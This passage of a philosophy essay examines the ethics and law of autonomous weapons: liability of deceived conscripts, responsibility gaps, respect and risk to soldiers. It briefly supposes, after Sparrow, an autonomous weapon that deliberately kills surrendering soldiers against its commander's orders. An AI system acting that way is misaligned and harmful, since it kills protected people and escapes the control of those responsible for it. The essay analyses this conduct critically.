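Soldiers' excuses are only one of the reasons Eggert gives for the law's equal treatment of the two sides. Besides the uncertainty about whose cause is just, she mentions a long-standing convention that soldiers do not answer for the justice of their war, and the fear that challenging it might destabilize a fragile system. She then sets these considerations aside. But if they are enough to justify the permission without the excuses, the permission could still hold if machines replaced soldiers.

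Replacing riflemen with AWS does nothing to settle which country is the aggressor, so uncertainty about the cause clearly remains. There is also still a need for rules that both sides will keep. Sutherland (2023) says in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm* that the purpose of a neutral law is to limit the destruction of war. Machines can cause that destruction just as soldiers can.

Some of the other reasons are weaker when applied to machines. McMahan's worry about discouraging surrender, for example, does not apply to a rule that only limits what machines may attack. Forbidding a machine to defend itself also isn't unfair to it, because it isn't alive. But fairness still matters when the machine is protecting people. If the law requires the invader's AWS to hold its fire while guarding a trench full of deceived conscripts, those blameless soldiers lose some of their protection.

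The remaining reasons support treating both sides equally, but they do not determine how much killing the law should permit. If the law forbade every AWS to target people, it would be as neutral as IHL is now, and nobody would have to decide who started the war. So Eggert can still argue for stricter rules for machines, as long as they apply equally to invaders and defenders. It is much harder for her to defend legal rules that depend on whose cause is just.

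Other arguments for stricter treatment don't involve excuses. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that people object to lethal autonomous weapons partly because using them disrespects their targets by violating a "martial contract". If soldiers may kill each other because of an understanding between them, that understanding may not cover killing by a machine. Someone could accept this argument while rejecting reductivism.

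Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their argument on the restraint that human soldiers can show. International humanitarian law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A sentry who sees an enemy cook fetching water may lawfully shoot him, or may choose to spare him. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon could be more precise than a human and better at obeying the law. They worry that it would systematically use all the force the law authorizes. If so, the same rules would lead to more killing when machines followed them than when soldiers did.

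This seems a stronger objection to copying the soldier's legal rules than the argument from excuses. It applies in just wars as well as unjust ones, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the cook is responsible for. A developer could reply by programming some restraint into the machine, such as a rule against firing at lone soldiers carrying water. That would probably not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who think the freedom to refrain from using one's legal powers is fundamental to human dignity and conclude that humans must keep meaningful control over the weapons.

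### Self-driving cars and Double Divergence

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert also compares AWS with self-driving cars. We don't usually think people must make great sacrifices for the greater good. If you could save five strangers only by giving up your own life, you would normally be allowed to refuse. A state, however, has to value all its citizens' lives equally. When it regulates self-driving cars, it must decide whether owners may set them to favour the people inside or the cars must minimize harm overall, even if this sometimes kills a passenger.

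She calls this the Problem of Partiality. Part of the problem is whether manufacturers, governments or individual citizens have the authority to choose the setting. She doesn't try to solve it, although she suggests in a footnote that people might fairly bear the risks of impartial software if they stood to benefit from it and would reasonably consent to it. Her main claim is that if a car must not do for its passengers what they could permissibly do for themselves, then different principles apply to the car and the passengers.

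The passenger is a better example of divergence than the excused soldier, because she has a real permission. She does nothing wrong by refusing to sacrifice herself. (The example is less clear if her own car is about to hit the five people, since killing them is different from declining to save them.)

The machine may not be what creates this conflict between a private person, who is allowed to favour herself, and a public authority, which has to be impartial. The same conflict would arise if a government had to write a rule telling human drivers when to swerve. Eggert concedes that the problem may only be a case of the general tension between individual rights and overall welfare, but says her point stands if self-driving cars make that tension worse. The comparison with war is also imperfect because a soldier, unlike a private driver, already acts for the state.

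Eggert puts cars and weapons together in a thesis she calls Double Divergence, which makes two claims:

- Human beings are subject to the same principles on the road and in war, but machines are not. A self-driving car must aim to minimize harm overall, while an AWS must attack only liable targets.
- The principles for each machine also differ from those for a human being in the same situation. A self-driving car differs from a driver, and an AWS differs from a soldier.

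She thinks this may make the conduct of autonomous systems a separate area of morality. It might even require a new category, "autonomising", alongside the traditional ones of doing and allowing harm.

The claim that cars and weapons are subject to different principles is hard to defend. Drivers and soldiers also have very different aims, yet Eggert thinks a single morality covers both. It requires different things of them because their circumstances differ, and the same could be true of machines.

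Suppose every machine followed this principle: do not harm people who are not liable unless doing so prevents a much greater harm, and keep unavoidable harm to a minimum. On an ordinary road nobody is liable to be killed, so the car mostly has to keep harm low. At the bridge some people may be liable, so the autonomous weapon has to take into account who they are.

The right aims for a machine depend on the facts of the situation. If a man drives a van at a crowd and a self-driving car can stop him only by ramming the van, his liability matters, and it would be strange for the car to give his injuries the same weight as the crowd's. If a flying autonomous weapon loses power over a city and can steer towards a street with one person in it or a street with five, none of those people is liable, so the weapon should minimize harm, as a car should in the same situation.

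This difference affects how people can argue about the rules, though Eggert might say that it, too, is only a difference in wording. If one principle covers both humans and machines, those who want a stricter rule for an AWS have to name a relevant fact, for example that it has no life to lose or cannot read a face. Others can check whether the fact is true and argue about whether it matters. If a separate morality applies to machines, it is unclear how anyone would find out what it requires.

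### What a sensor would have to establish about the conscript

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert raises the possibility of a law that would let autonomous weapons harm only people who are "overwhelmingly likely" to be morally liable. Suppose the defenders have programmed their machine to follow this rule, and the deceived conscript is walking towards it.

Under existing law, whoever uses the machine has to know whether the target is an enemy soldier and whether he is out of the fight. A sensor may misread the signs, but they are mostly in a person's body and behaviour, so better sensors could help.

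Liability also depends on facts that nobody on the bridge could see. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) asks how being tricked affects an attacker's liability. In his main case, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. There is no bomb, but Bianca reasonably believes that she must kill Clint to save many people, and she attacks him.

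Renzo is willing to grant that Bianca is as responsible for her attack as she would be if an optical illusion had misled her. But Al wronged her by tricking her into attacking an innocent man, so he owes it to her to bear the harm needed to stop the attack. If Clint can save himself by killing either of them, he should kill Al, and Bianca is not liable. If killing Al would not save him, Bianca is as liable as she would be after an honest mistake. Renzo calls this the Pre-emption Principle. It applies only when the manipulator misleads someone intentionally and acts culpably or recklessly. If Al had sincerely believed there was a bomb, the principle would not apply.

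At the bridge, the conscript is in Bianca's position, the minister who lied to him is in Al's, and the defender is in Clint's. Attacking a minister in a distant capital usually won't stop soldiers who are already crossing, so the conscript may be liable. But if a strike on the ministry would halt the advance at once, then on Renzo's view the conscript would not be liable, as long as the minister had lied deliberately. If the minister had honestly and reasonably believed his own story, the principle would not protect the conscript. Two conscripts could have the same orders and beliefs and walk towards the bridge in the same way, yet the machine might be allowed to kill only one of them because of what a politician privately believed.

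The conscript's behaviour can still make him liable. Renzo thinks Othello is liable even though Iago deceives him, because killing Desdemona would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful. Similarly, if the conscript starts shooting the civilians he believes he has come to free, he is liable despite having been lied to. A sensor could perhaps detect the shooting, but by then he would also be committing a crime under existing law.

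A younger conscript would make the problem harder. Sutherland argues that child soldiers are usually less responsible than adults, because of their age, coercion, ignorance, or the drugs and alcohol their leaders give them. But she rejects the idea that they are never responsible, since many are teenagers, some enlist voluntarily, and former child soldiers often express guilt. She notes that 22.1 per cent of recruits to the British armed forces in 2020 were under 18. An AWS could not determine a young soldier's liability from his age alone, even if it estimated his age perfectly. It would also need to know how he joined, what he understood and whether anyone had threatened or drugged him.

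Sutherland thinks liability comes in degrees. She rejects capping the harm that defenders may do to someone who is only slightly responsible, because a cap might allow them to break an attacker's leg even when only killing him would stop the attack. She thinks defenders must instead accept some harm to themselves to avoid harming him more than his responsibility warrants. She uses Robert Nozick's example of a person falling down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom, who can vaporize him with a ray gun. Sutherland thinks the trapped person should catch him if the only injury would be a broken arm. A yes-or-no test of liability can't account for degrees of responsibility, so the machine would need an estimate of how responsible each attacker was and several ways to respond.

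Eggert's phrase "overwhelmingly likely" allows for some uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that eight out of ten soldiers in the invading army are liable, and the sensors cannot distinguish them from the rest. Each soldier is then 80 per cent likely to be liable, so a rule meant to assess individuals treats them all the same. If the threshold is 95 per cent, the machine may not attack any of them. If it is 75 per cent, it may attack all of them, including the two in ten who are not liable.

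The figure of eight out of ten would depend on a philosophical theory. On McMahan's view, even slight responsibility can make a soldier liable, so nearly every invader might pass the threshold. If liability requires much more responsibility, as one side of Lazar's dilemma supposes, hardly any would. Better sensors would not settle which threshold is right. Philosophers also disagree about what else liability requires. Many hold that people are liable only if what they do would wrong someone, while *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) argues that acting impermissibly can be enough even when it wrongs nobody. Invaders who kill defenders presumably meet both conditions, so this disagreement would not affect the machine at the bridge, but a government would still be writing a contested concept into law.

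The rule could also be stricter than morality. Bowen and Goodrich distinguish liability from a lesser-evil justification, which could justify the deaths near the munitions factory. Suppose the conscript is not liable but is about to blow up the bridge while refugees are crossing it. A human defender could justifiably shoot him to save them, but a machine limited to liable targets would have to let him do it. Eggert accepts lesser-evil justifications in general, so she could allow an exception. The machine, or whoever set its rules, would then have to weigh lives against each other as well as judge liability.

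### Two bodies of law

Eggert presents this rule as part of a larger possibility, in which human soldiers would remain under IHL and AWS would have a separate, stricter body of law. She has serious doubts about it. Making different laws for different types of weapon seems "impossibly impracticable" to her, and she thinks it would be hard to define autonomy, distinguish its degrees and determine who is liable.

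She may be too pessimistic about having different laws for different weapons. States already prohibit or restrict particular kinds under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But they can ban a weapon because of how it injures people without investigating the moral responsibility of the people it hits.

The boundary between the two laws would cause more trouble. A ship's defensive gun with an automatic mode would be under IHL while an operator approves each target. Once he switches it to automatic, the stricter law would apply, and the pilot of an approaching aircraft would gain protection because the gun's mode had changed. A commander who preferred the looser law could have someone press a button before each shot. Shany and Shereshevsky report critics' concern that people defer too readily to a machine's recommendations, so the person at the button might add little judgment.

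Separate laws for soldiers and AWS would also protect the conscript rather erratically. Suppose a defending rifleman and an AWS are side by side at the bridge. The rifleman may lawfully shoot the conscript, but the AWS may not. Eggert can explain this by saying that the law makes an allowance for the rifleman, and that the conscript has the same rights against both. That is consistent, but the commander can order the rifleman to fire. The stricter law would save the conscript only if no soldier was available to shoot him, or if the soldier chose not to.

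Eggert thinks it may be more desirable to give human rights law a larger role in war. Until a law based on individual rights is feasible, she suggests limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on physical property, or to non-lethal means such as sound waves and non-blinding lasers. Either limit could apply equally to both sides without requiring a machine to determine what a conscript believed or who had lied to him.

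Limiting AWS to attacking property would still require deciding whether they may attack vehicles with people inside. If an AWS may destroy a crewed tank because the tank is property, the conscript loses his protection when he climbs in. If it may not, it could still attack targets such as incoming missiles, empty vehicles and unattended radars, but the defenders would need soldiers to stop the tank.

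## Whether the rules bind the weapon or the people who use it

Rules about what a rifle may be fired at apply to the person holding it. The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks the same is true of an autonomous weapon, although a separate law for such weapons would seem to give the machine rules of its own. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), he argues that an autonomous weapon takes its goals from people, and that it can malfunction but cannot commit a war crime. He quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, who holds that morality and legality belong to the whole system, people as well as machines. If an autonomous weapon distinguishes a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, it is applying a judgement about surrender that people made beforehand.

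Michael Robillard makes a similar argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. According to Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, he argues that an autonomous weapon follows conditional orders people have programmed into it and makes no decisions of its own, so its designers are responsible for the deaths it causes.

If the rules bind people rather than the weapon, "the machine may not attack the child" is shorthand for people's duties. Engineers must not build a machine that will fire at the child, and a commander must not switch one on where it is likely to do so. A rule for the machine is then a design requirement, usually chosen by people who are not under fire.

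Most of Eggert's question remains despite this objection. A lift can't break a rule, but building regulations can require that its doors never close on anyone's hand, even if we would have forgiven a lift attendant for doing it once. A government could likewise hold an AWS to a stricter standard than a soldier without assuming that the AWS has duties. But if the weapon is a tool, its lack of excuses is no reason for a stricter rule. Its makers and users would need some other reason to demand more of it than the law demands of a soldier.

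### Excuses at the bridge and in the laboratory

One such reason is that designers work in safety and have time to think. It would carry less weight if a commander's excuses also applied to them. Suppose an engineer writes a target profile that treats any long, rigid object held at the waist as a rifle. Seven months later, a commander under mortar fire switches on the machine at the bridge, and it kills the child with the toy gun. The commander had half a minute and no way to check the profile, which at least partly excuses him. The engineer wasn't under those constraints when she wrote the profile, so his excuse doesn't apply to her.

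She may have an excuse of her own. Perhaps the army told her the weapon would guard empty desert, and somebody later moved it to a bridge that villagers use. Or perhaps she built exactly what the regulations required and reasonably didn't know they were too lax. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, consider a road-bridge engineer in the second position and find it plausible that the public is then responsible for any deaths. A government could also threaten her, but it would have to keep up the threat for months.

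The weapon's designer, though, may know less than a soldier does about whether the war is just. She might design a weapon for national defence in peacetime, and a different government could use it to invade another country ten years later. It would be odd to blame her for that invasion, but her ignorance of it doesn't excuse the commander who takes part. A rule about toy guns therefore has to bind mainly the designers, while a requirement that the war have a just cause has to bind mainly the people who deploy and activate the weapon.

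### When nobody chose what the machine did

The tool objection is most convincing for machines that do roughly what their makers expected. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a more independent one. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, without any targeting error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should charge here, and rejects each candidate:

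- The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
- The commander is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys. She answers for her orders, but not for acts that go against them.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer and choose as people do, its life would matter too, and sending it in place of a soldier would save nothing.

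Simpson and Müller call this the responsibility trilemma. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. War-crimes courts would also have nobody to prosecute. He admits that accidents happen in any war, but thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

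Eggert finds a further problem, which she calls Agency Without Duties. On the usual view, my right not to be killed corresponds to your duty not to kill me, and you violate the right by breaching the duty. A machine has no duties, so if it kills an innocent person and we can't trace the death to a human's breach of duty, it is unclear how anyone has violated the victim's rights. She considers and rejects three responses.

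The first view treats the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack. Eggert objects that the victim had a right not to be harmed, and that violating a right has consequences, such as a claim to compensation. The second view borrows from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would give the victim a stronger claim, but McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is under no moral constraint and so can't violate rights. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view would require a new kind of agent, one that can violate duties but can't really fulfil them.

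Her third response, the "moral room", adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A machine could follow a moral rulebook and act as though it knew that civilians have rights. Eggert argues that it still wouldn't be doing its duty, because duty requires knowing that morality constrains you and choosing accordingly.

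The machine lacks "moral receptiveness". A receptive agent can see that a situation has moral features, can reason about how they fit together even in an unfamiliar case, and cares about getting the decision right. Eggert thinks some decisions should be difficult. A person who has to sacrifice one innocent life to save five ought to find it troubling, and something is wrong with an agent that doesn't. She accepts that moral receptiveness doesn't matter for sorting recycling, but argues that we owe it to each other to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can want to do the right thing, which is also why we would not appoint a psychopath as a judge.

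Riesen could reply that the tool doesn't need to be receptive if the engineers and the commander are. That seems right for a missile-defence gun but less convincing at the bridge, where something unforeseen may happen. A soldier might carry a wounded child towards the machine, and the engineer, however scrupulous in March, can't respond to him.

### Faultless deaths and the fair distribution of risk

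Simpson and Müller accept that some of these deaths may be nobody's fault, but they still defend AWS. They first deny that a nearly autonomous machine would leave the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow describes. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act but not to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller point out that killings by the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda are clearly the responsibility of its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children. A government that sends out a machine with poor judgement is negligent in the same way as someone who hands a dangerous tool to a person who isn't competent to use it.

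They then ask what engineers owe the public, using a road bridge as an example. A bridge has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, and the builder is responsible if the bridge breaks because the concrete contained too much sand. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making it strong enough would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

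We can't tell from a single failure whether some products meet their standard. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. If one man hallucinates after taking it, we still don't know whether the drug meets that standard. The company may owe him compensation, but if the drug meets the standard, nobody is to blame.

Simpson and Müller apply this scheme to autonomous weapons. Governments must set the tolerance level and test weapons against it, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapons only in the conditions for which they are approved. Anyone who fails in these duties can be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody may be to blame. These deaths could be justified in the same way as those near the munitions factory.

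This depends on whether morality allows any failures at all. The obvious objection to allowing some is that the country using the machines takes its own soldiers out of danger and exposes the other side's civilians to a new risk they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world like *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads drive and everyone else walks. They accept the principle behind the objection, James Lenman's Precaution Thesis, which requires people who impose a risk to take all reasonable precautions, in a way they can justify to each person at risk and not just to the group.

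They illustrate it with a population of 20 million. Lenman devised policies E and F, and they add G and H:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
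| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if the government had done nothing, and they could reasonably object. Under G nobody is worse off than before, although some people gain more than others. H would be fairer still, if it were available.

Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can remove all risk to the soldiers they replace while reducing, though not eliminating, the risk to the enemy's civilians. This argument works only if those civilians face less risk than they would in a war fought by human armies. They compare the machines to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, but it is still good for the villagers if it makes them less likely to drown.

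They conclude that autonomous weapons must pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, such as machines that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery crossing a border. They don't claim that the conditions are sufficient, since autonomous weapons might, for instance, make governments more willing to go to war.

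The dam comparison assumes that nobody is to blame for the flood, but at the bridge, the invader is responsible for its human army too. The invader could stay at home, so telling the invaded country's civilians that machines will kill fewer of them than soldiers would is a poor justification. Sparrow makes a related point in *Robots and Respect* about the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He says that they may well prefer the strikes, but that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not meaningfully consented to either. Simpson and Müller have a better case for the defender's machines, provided that the defenders would have been justified in fighting with soldiers.

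Their answer to the trilemma is strong on blame. It shows that a weapon's makers can be to blame even when its behavior in a particular case is unpredictable, and that a death nobody is to blame for isn't always a reason to give up a technology. But the relatives of the surrendering soldiers would get less from it than Sparrow thinks they deserve. Somebody could truthfully tell them that the government had accepted a certain error rate and that their son was one of the errors.

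Other writers look for a person who can answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever it does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Eggert notes that compensation, unlike punishment, doesn't require a culpable person. She thinks it is better, other things being equal, if someone can put a wrong right, but that it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths so that someone can be held responsible.

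Riesen welcomes spreading blame from young soldiers to companies, regulators and governments. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three civilians, and would rather have a panel of eleven people vote on it than leave it to one commander, even if both were equally likely to decide correctly. He thinks guilt, like pain, is worse when one person bears all of it. He admits that a drone pilot who shares the responsibility might become less careful, but says this can't happen to a machine. However, the people who test the machine could easily become less careful, and the life of the child at the bridge depends on their care.

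### Giving up a right to another soldier

Simpson and Müller's account does not require a human to select the target. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think it matters whether a human does, even if the machine never makes a mistake, because of how soldiers come to have permission to kill each other.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins begin with the police. They argue that people have a duty to support just institutions that protect others, so in a reasonably just country a suspect gives up his claim not to be arrested, provided the officers follow the rules. The same is true of a tourist, because the duty extends to foreign institutions. In war, they argue, it extends to the enemy's army, so a soldier who enlists gives up his right not to be targeted by enemies who obey the rules. Benbaji and Statman describe much the same exchange. The soldier hasn't expressly agreed to this. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins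 claim only that we can model him as having done so, and they leave conscripts aside.

The soldier gives up a specific right to specific people, who must be capable of having duties. If he gave up his right to life altogether, anyone could kill him. To have duties, people must understand what they are doing when they take a life, not just follow rules reliably. They learn this from having plans of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has no such experience. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think it is less able to understand killing than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. They would also say that an army wrongs its enemies if it sends trained dogs or children to kill them.

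A commander can't transfer her own permission to attack to a machine, just as letting your accountant see your tax papers doesn't allow him to send them to another firm. On this view, using an autonomous weapon against soldiers wrongs them, even if the same attack would have been lawful had a human made it.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins discuss an objection. If an AWS is simple, it is just a tool, and the commander is the one who targets the enemy. If it is sophisticated enough to obey the moral rules of war, then perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers can give up their rights to it after all. They accept the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated one could obey the rules better than soldiers do without being a moral agent. Soldiers break rules partly because they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly, and a machine could avoid those errors without understanding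 morality.

That reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that the sophisticated machine, rather than the commander, does the targeting. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and determines without a doctor's input when to give a shock. The patient consented to treatment by a doctor, and nobody thinks he also had to waive a right against the device, however good it becomes at reading his heartbeat. If soldiers can waive rights against an enemy commander, the waiver could presumably cover the weapons she uses. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins need to explain why greater skill would make a weapon the commander's delegate rather than her tool.

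Their argument also assumes that soldiers are morally equal, which at least some of the three accept. If McMahan is right, the willing invader at the bridge lost his right by being responsible for an unjust threat, not by giving it up to anybody, and it is hard to see why he would regain it when a machine aims at him.

### Respect as a convention

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, we must aim at him as a subject. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, it can seem that nobody has decided whether that person should die, though Sparrow recognizes that this view treats the weapon as the killer. If the weapon is only a means by which an officer kills, the officer may have the required relationship to the victims without knowing who they are.

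Sparrow then considers what attitude sending a robot to kill someone expresses. Most people think it is wrong to mutilate an enemy's corpse, even though a corpse can't suffer, because doing so shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. Which acts count as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks the duty to respect our enemies is more fundamental than any custom, but that shared understandings determine much of what it requires. Surveys suggest that most people find it abhorrent to send a robot to kill someone, so he concludes that doing so is disrespectful and that states would be justified in banning it.

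A response in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), argues that the difference between AWS and accepted weapons is illusory. It also suggests that using AWS would be consistent with respect if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. Simpson and Müller agree that respect depends partly on convention, and they expect the convention to change. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first but got used to them, and Simpson and Müller think people will likewise stop finding death by robot especially horrifying as robots become common.

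They may be right that people will stop minding the insult, but that does not justify insulting them now. The prediction is also uncertain, because a ban could sustain people's revulsion. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case much weaker than critics of AWS might like. If he is right, using AWS against people is wrong now but may stop being wrong if conventions change, even if the machines stay the same.

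### Artillery, missiles and mines

Artillery crews often fire at places where they can't see anyone, and their shells kill whoever is there. Neither argument implies that this is wrong. On the contract view, it is acceptable because the gunners do the targeting and can understand what it means to kill. On Sparrow's view, it is acceptable because artillery is an accepted custom of war. Simpson and Müller reply that only a romantic attached to medieval chivalry would still object to artillery, and that people could come to accept robots in the same way as they grow familiar with them.

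A missile officer on a submarine may be a thousand miles from the people she kills. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say that she still makes the decision to kill and can feel how serious it is, even if distance makes that feeling easier to avoid. Sparrow concedes that she probably doesn't know who her victims are, and that many people are uneasy about killing at such a distance. He thinks the comparison could be as much a reason to object to the missile as to accept autonomous weapons.

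Anti-personnel mines are a harder case for the contract view. A mine kills whoever steps on it, with no human decision about that person and no ability to recognise a surrender. But it is a simple device, so by the concession Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make, the soldier who buried it is the one who kills. Their objection therefore applies to a sophisticated machine that would have let a surrendering soldier live, but not to the mine. Sparrow's view handles mines better. In 2007 he argued that part of what is wrong with them is that nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and since 1997 many states have joined a treaty banning them. But the treaty gives his appeal to convention only limited support, because mines also maim civilians for years after a war ends, which would be reason enough to ban them.

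Sparrow's 2007 article describes the SLAM-ER, a cruise missile that can select a target once it reaches its area of operations. He thought weapons with this limited independence raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. If the officer who launches one is targeting the people in whatever it selects, then a commander who posts an AWS at the bridge seems to be targeting the soldiers who try to cross. If the officer isn't targeting them, the contract argument implies that it is also wrong to use the SLAM-ER, which was already in use in 2007.

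## Risks a soldier may refuse and a machine can take

When a small figure approaches the bridge at dusk holding something long, a sentry who waits for a better look may die, while a machine that waits may only be destroyed. Eggert's argument from excuses faced the problem that an excuse is not a permission, but a soldier who shoots to protect his own life often does have a permission. A machine has no life to protect, so this could be a better reason for giving it a stricter rule. How much stricter depends on how much risk the soldier has to accept.

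### What soldiers owe to civilians

In the First World War a British soldier, Frank Richards, had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He worried that there might be civilians inside, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans could then come out shooting. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) explains how Walzer used this case to criticize the traditional doctrine of double effect, which permits foreseen but unintended civilian deaths that pass the proportionality test. Walzer thought the doctrine was too easy to satisfy, since a soldier could think carefully about his intentions and then throw the same grenade. He argued that soldiers must also take due care, which means trying to avoid the deaths and accepting some risk to themselves to do so. He saw Richards's warning as what we expect of soldiers rather than as heroism.

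Walzer has never said how much risk is enough. In *Proportionality and Responsibility* (2020), he leaves the amount to officers' judgement, but says the extra risk must not endanger the mission, because then the risks the soldiers have already taken for it would be pointless.

Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, then the Israeli army's chief of intelligence, argue that a state must protect civilians in territory it effectively controls, even if doing so endangers its soldiers. Elsewhere, they say, it may put its soldiers' lives ahead of the lives of enemy civilians. They reason that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a very good reason to endanger him.

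Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied with four cases in which Hezbollah seizes an Israeli kibbutz and the army has to retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers must take the same risks in all four.

The two sides continued the argument in The New York Review of Books in 2009. Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must accept burdens to spare civilians, but said that these need not endanger any soldier. For example, Israel had made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during its operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people always stay behind because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go, and that finding out who is still there usually means sending soldiers to look.

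Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, imagine a soldier asking his state to justify the danger he is in. The state can point to the need to stop the enemy, but they don't think it can justify extra danger to spare the enemy's neighbours. They also argue that Walzer's own limit on risk counts against him, because separating fighters from civilians before an attack gives up surprise and so endangers the mission. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replies that sparing innocent people is itself a reason the state can give the soldier. He adds that proportionality, which Kasher and Yadlin accept, will sometimes rule out the safest attack, so they too must think some extra risk to soldiers is acceptable.

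Walzer seems right that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. Luban points out that a state has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy's violence, but everyone has a duty not to harm innocent people through their own violence, whatever the nationality of those people.

Luban also thinks soldiers may never shift more risk to civilians than they avoid themselves, because this would treat soldiers' lives as worth more than other people's. In his version of the cellar case, any civilians inside will be killed or injured unless Richards gives a warning. If there are Germans inside, he has a fifty per cent chance of being hurt if he gives a warning and is safe if he stays silent. If the cellar is as likely to hold civilians as Germans, staying silent therefore exposes civilians to twice the risk that Richards avoids, which exceeds Luban's limit.

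The law is vaguer. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "feasible" precautions, but Luban notes that the treaty doesn't specify how dangerous a precaution can be before it stops being feasible. Some delegations wanted feasibility to depend on everything relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC objected in its commentary that this was too broad, since an army could use it to excuse almost anything.

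### Sending a machine instead

A machine at the cellar door could shout the warning and wait. Kasher and Yadlin object to extra risk because someone would have to explain to the soldier why his life was in danger, and that objection does not apply to a machine. A precaution that is not feasible for a soldier, such as approaching a suspected gunman to see what he is holding, may also be feasible for a machine, without any change to Article 57.

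There is also a well-known argument that armies ought to send the machine. Riesen, on the Blog of the APA, describes the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, under which a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk it could avoid. In 2010, Strawser used it to argue that a military is obliged to use a remotely piloted drone instead of a crewed aircraft if the drone can carry out the same just action without a significant loss of capability. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he sees drones as continuing a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies.

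The principle covers only just actions, so an invader can't appeal to it, and other moral reasons can override it. Strawser thinks the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override it. Riesen disagrees, and would extend the principle to the psychological harm and guilt that soldiers suffer.

Even if Riesen is right, the principle supports sending the machine but doesn't settle how readily it should fire. Once an army has replaced a soldier to keep him safe, it can't also use his safety to justify letting the machine shoot as early as he would have.

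### How sure the gun should be

A simple calculation shows how much difference the soldier's life makes. Let *p* be the probability that the figure at the bridge is a real attacker, *F* the harm of shooting a harmless person, and *M* the harm of not shooting a real attacker. For now, the death of a real attacker counts as no harm.

Firing does harm only if the person is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire does harm only if the attack is real, so its expected harm is *pM*. Firing has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

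For a lone soldier who will certainly die if he doesn't shoot a real attacker, *M* equals *F* because one innocent life is at stake either way. The threshold is therefore 0.5, which matches Luban's one-to-one ceiling. If losing a machine is one-fiftieth as bad as a death, the machine's threshold is 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

| Who is at risk if the gun holds fire | *M* | Fire only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
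| A soldier the attacker will certainly kill | *F* | 0.50 |
| A soldier the attacker will kill one time in four | 0.25*F* | 0.80 |
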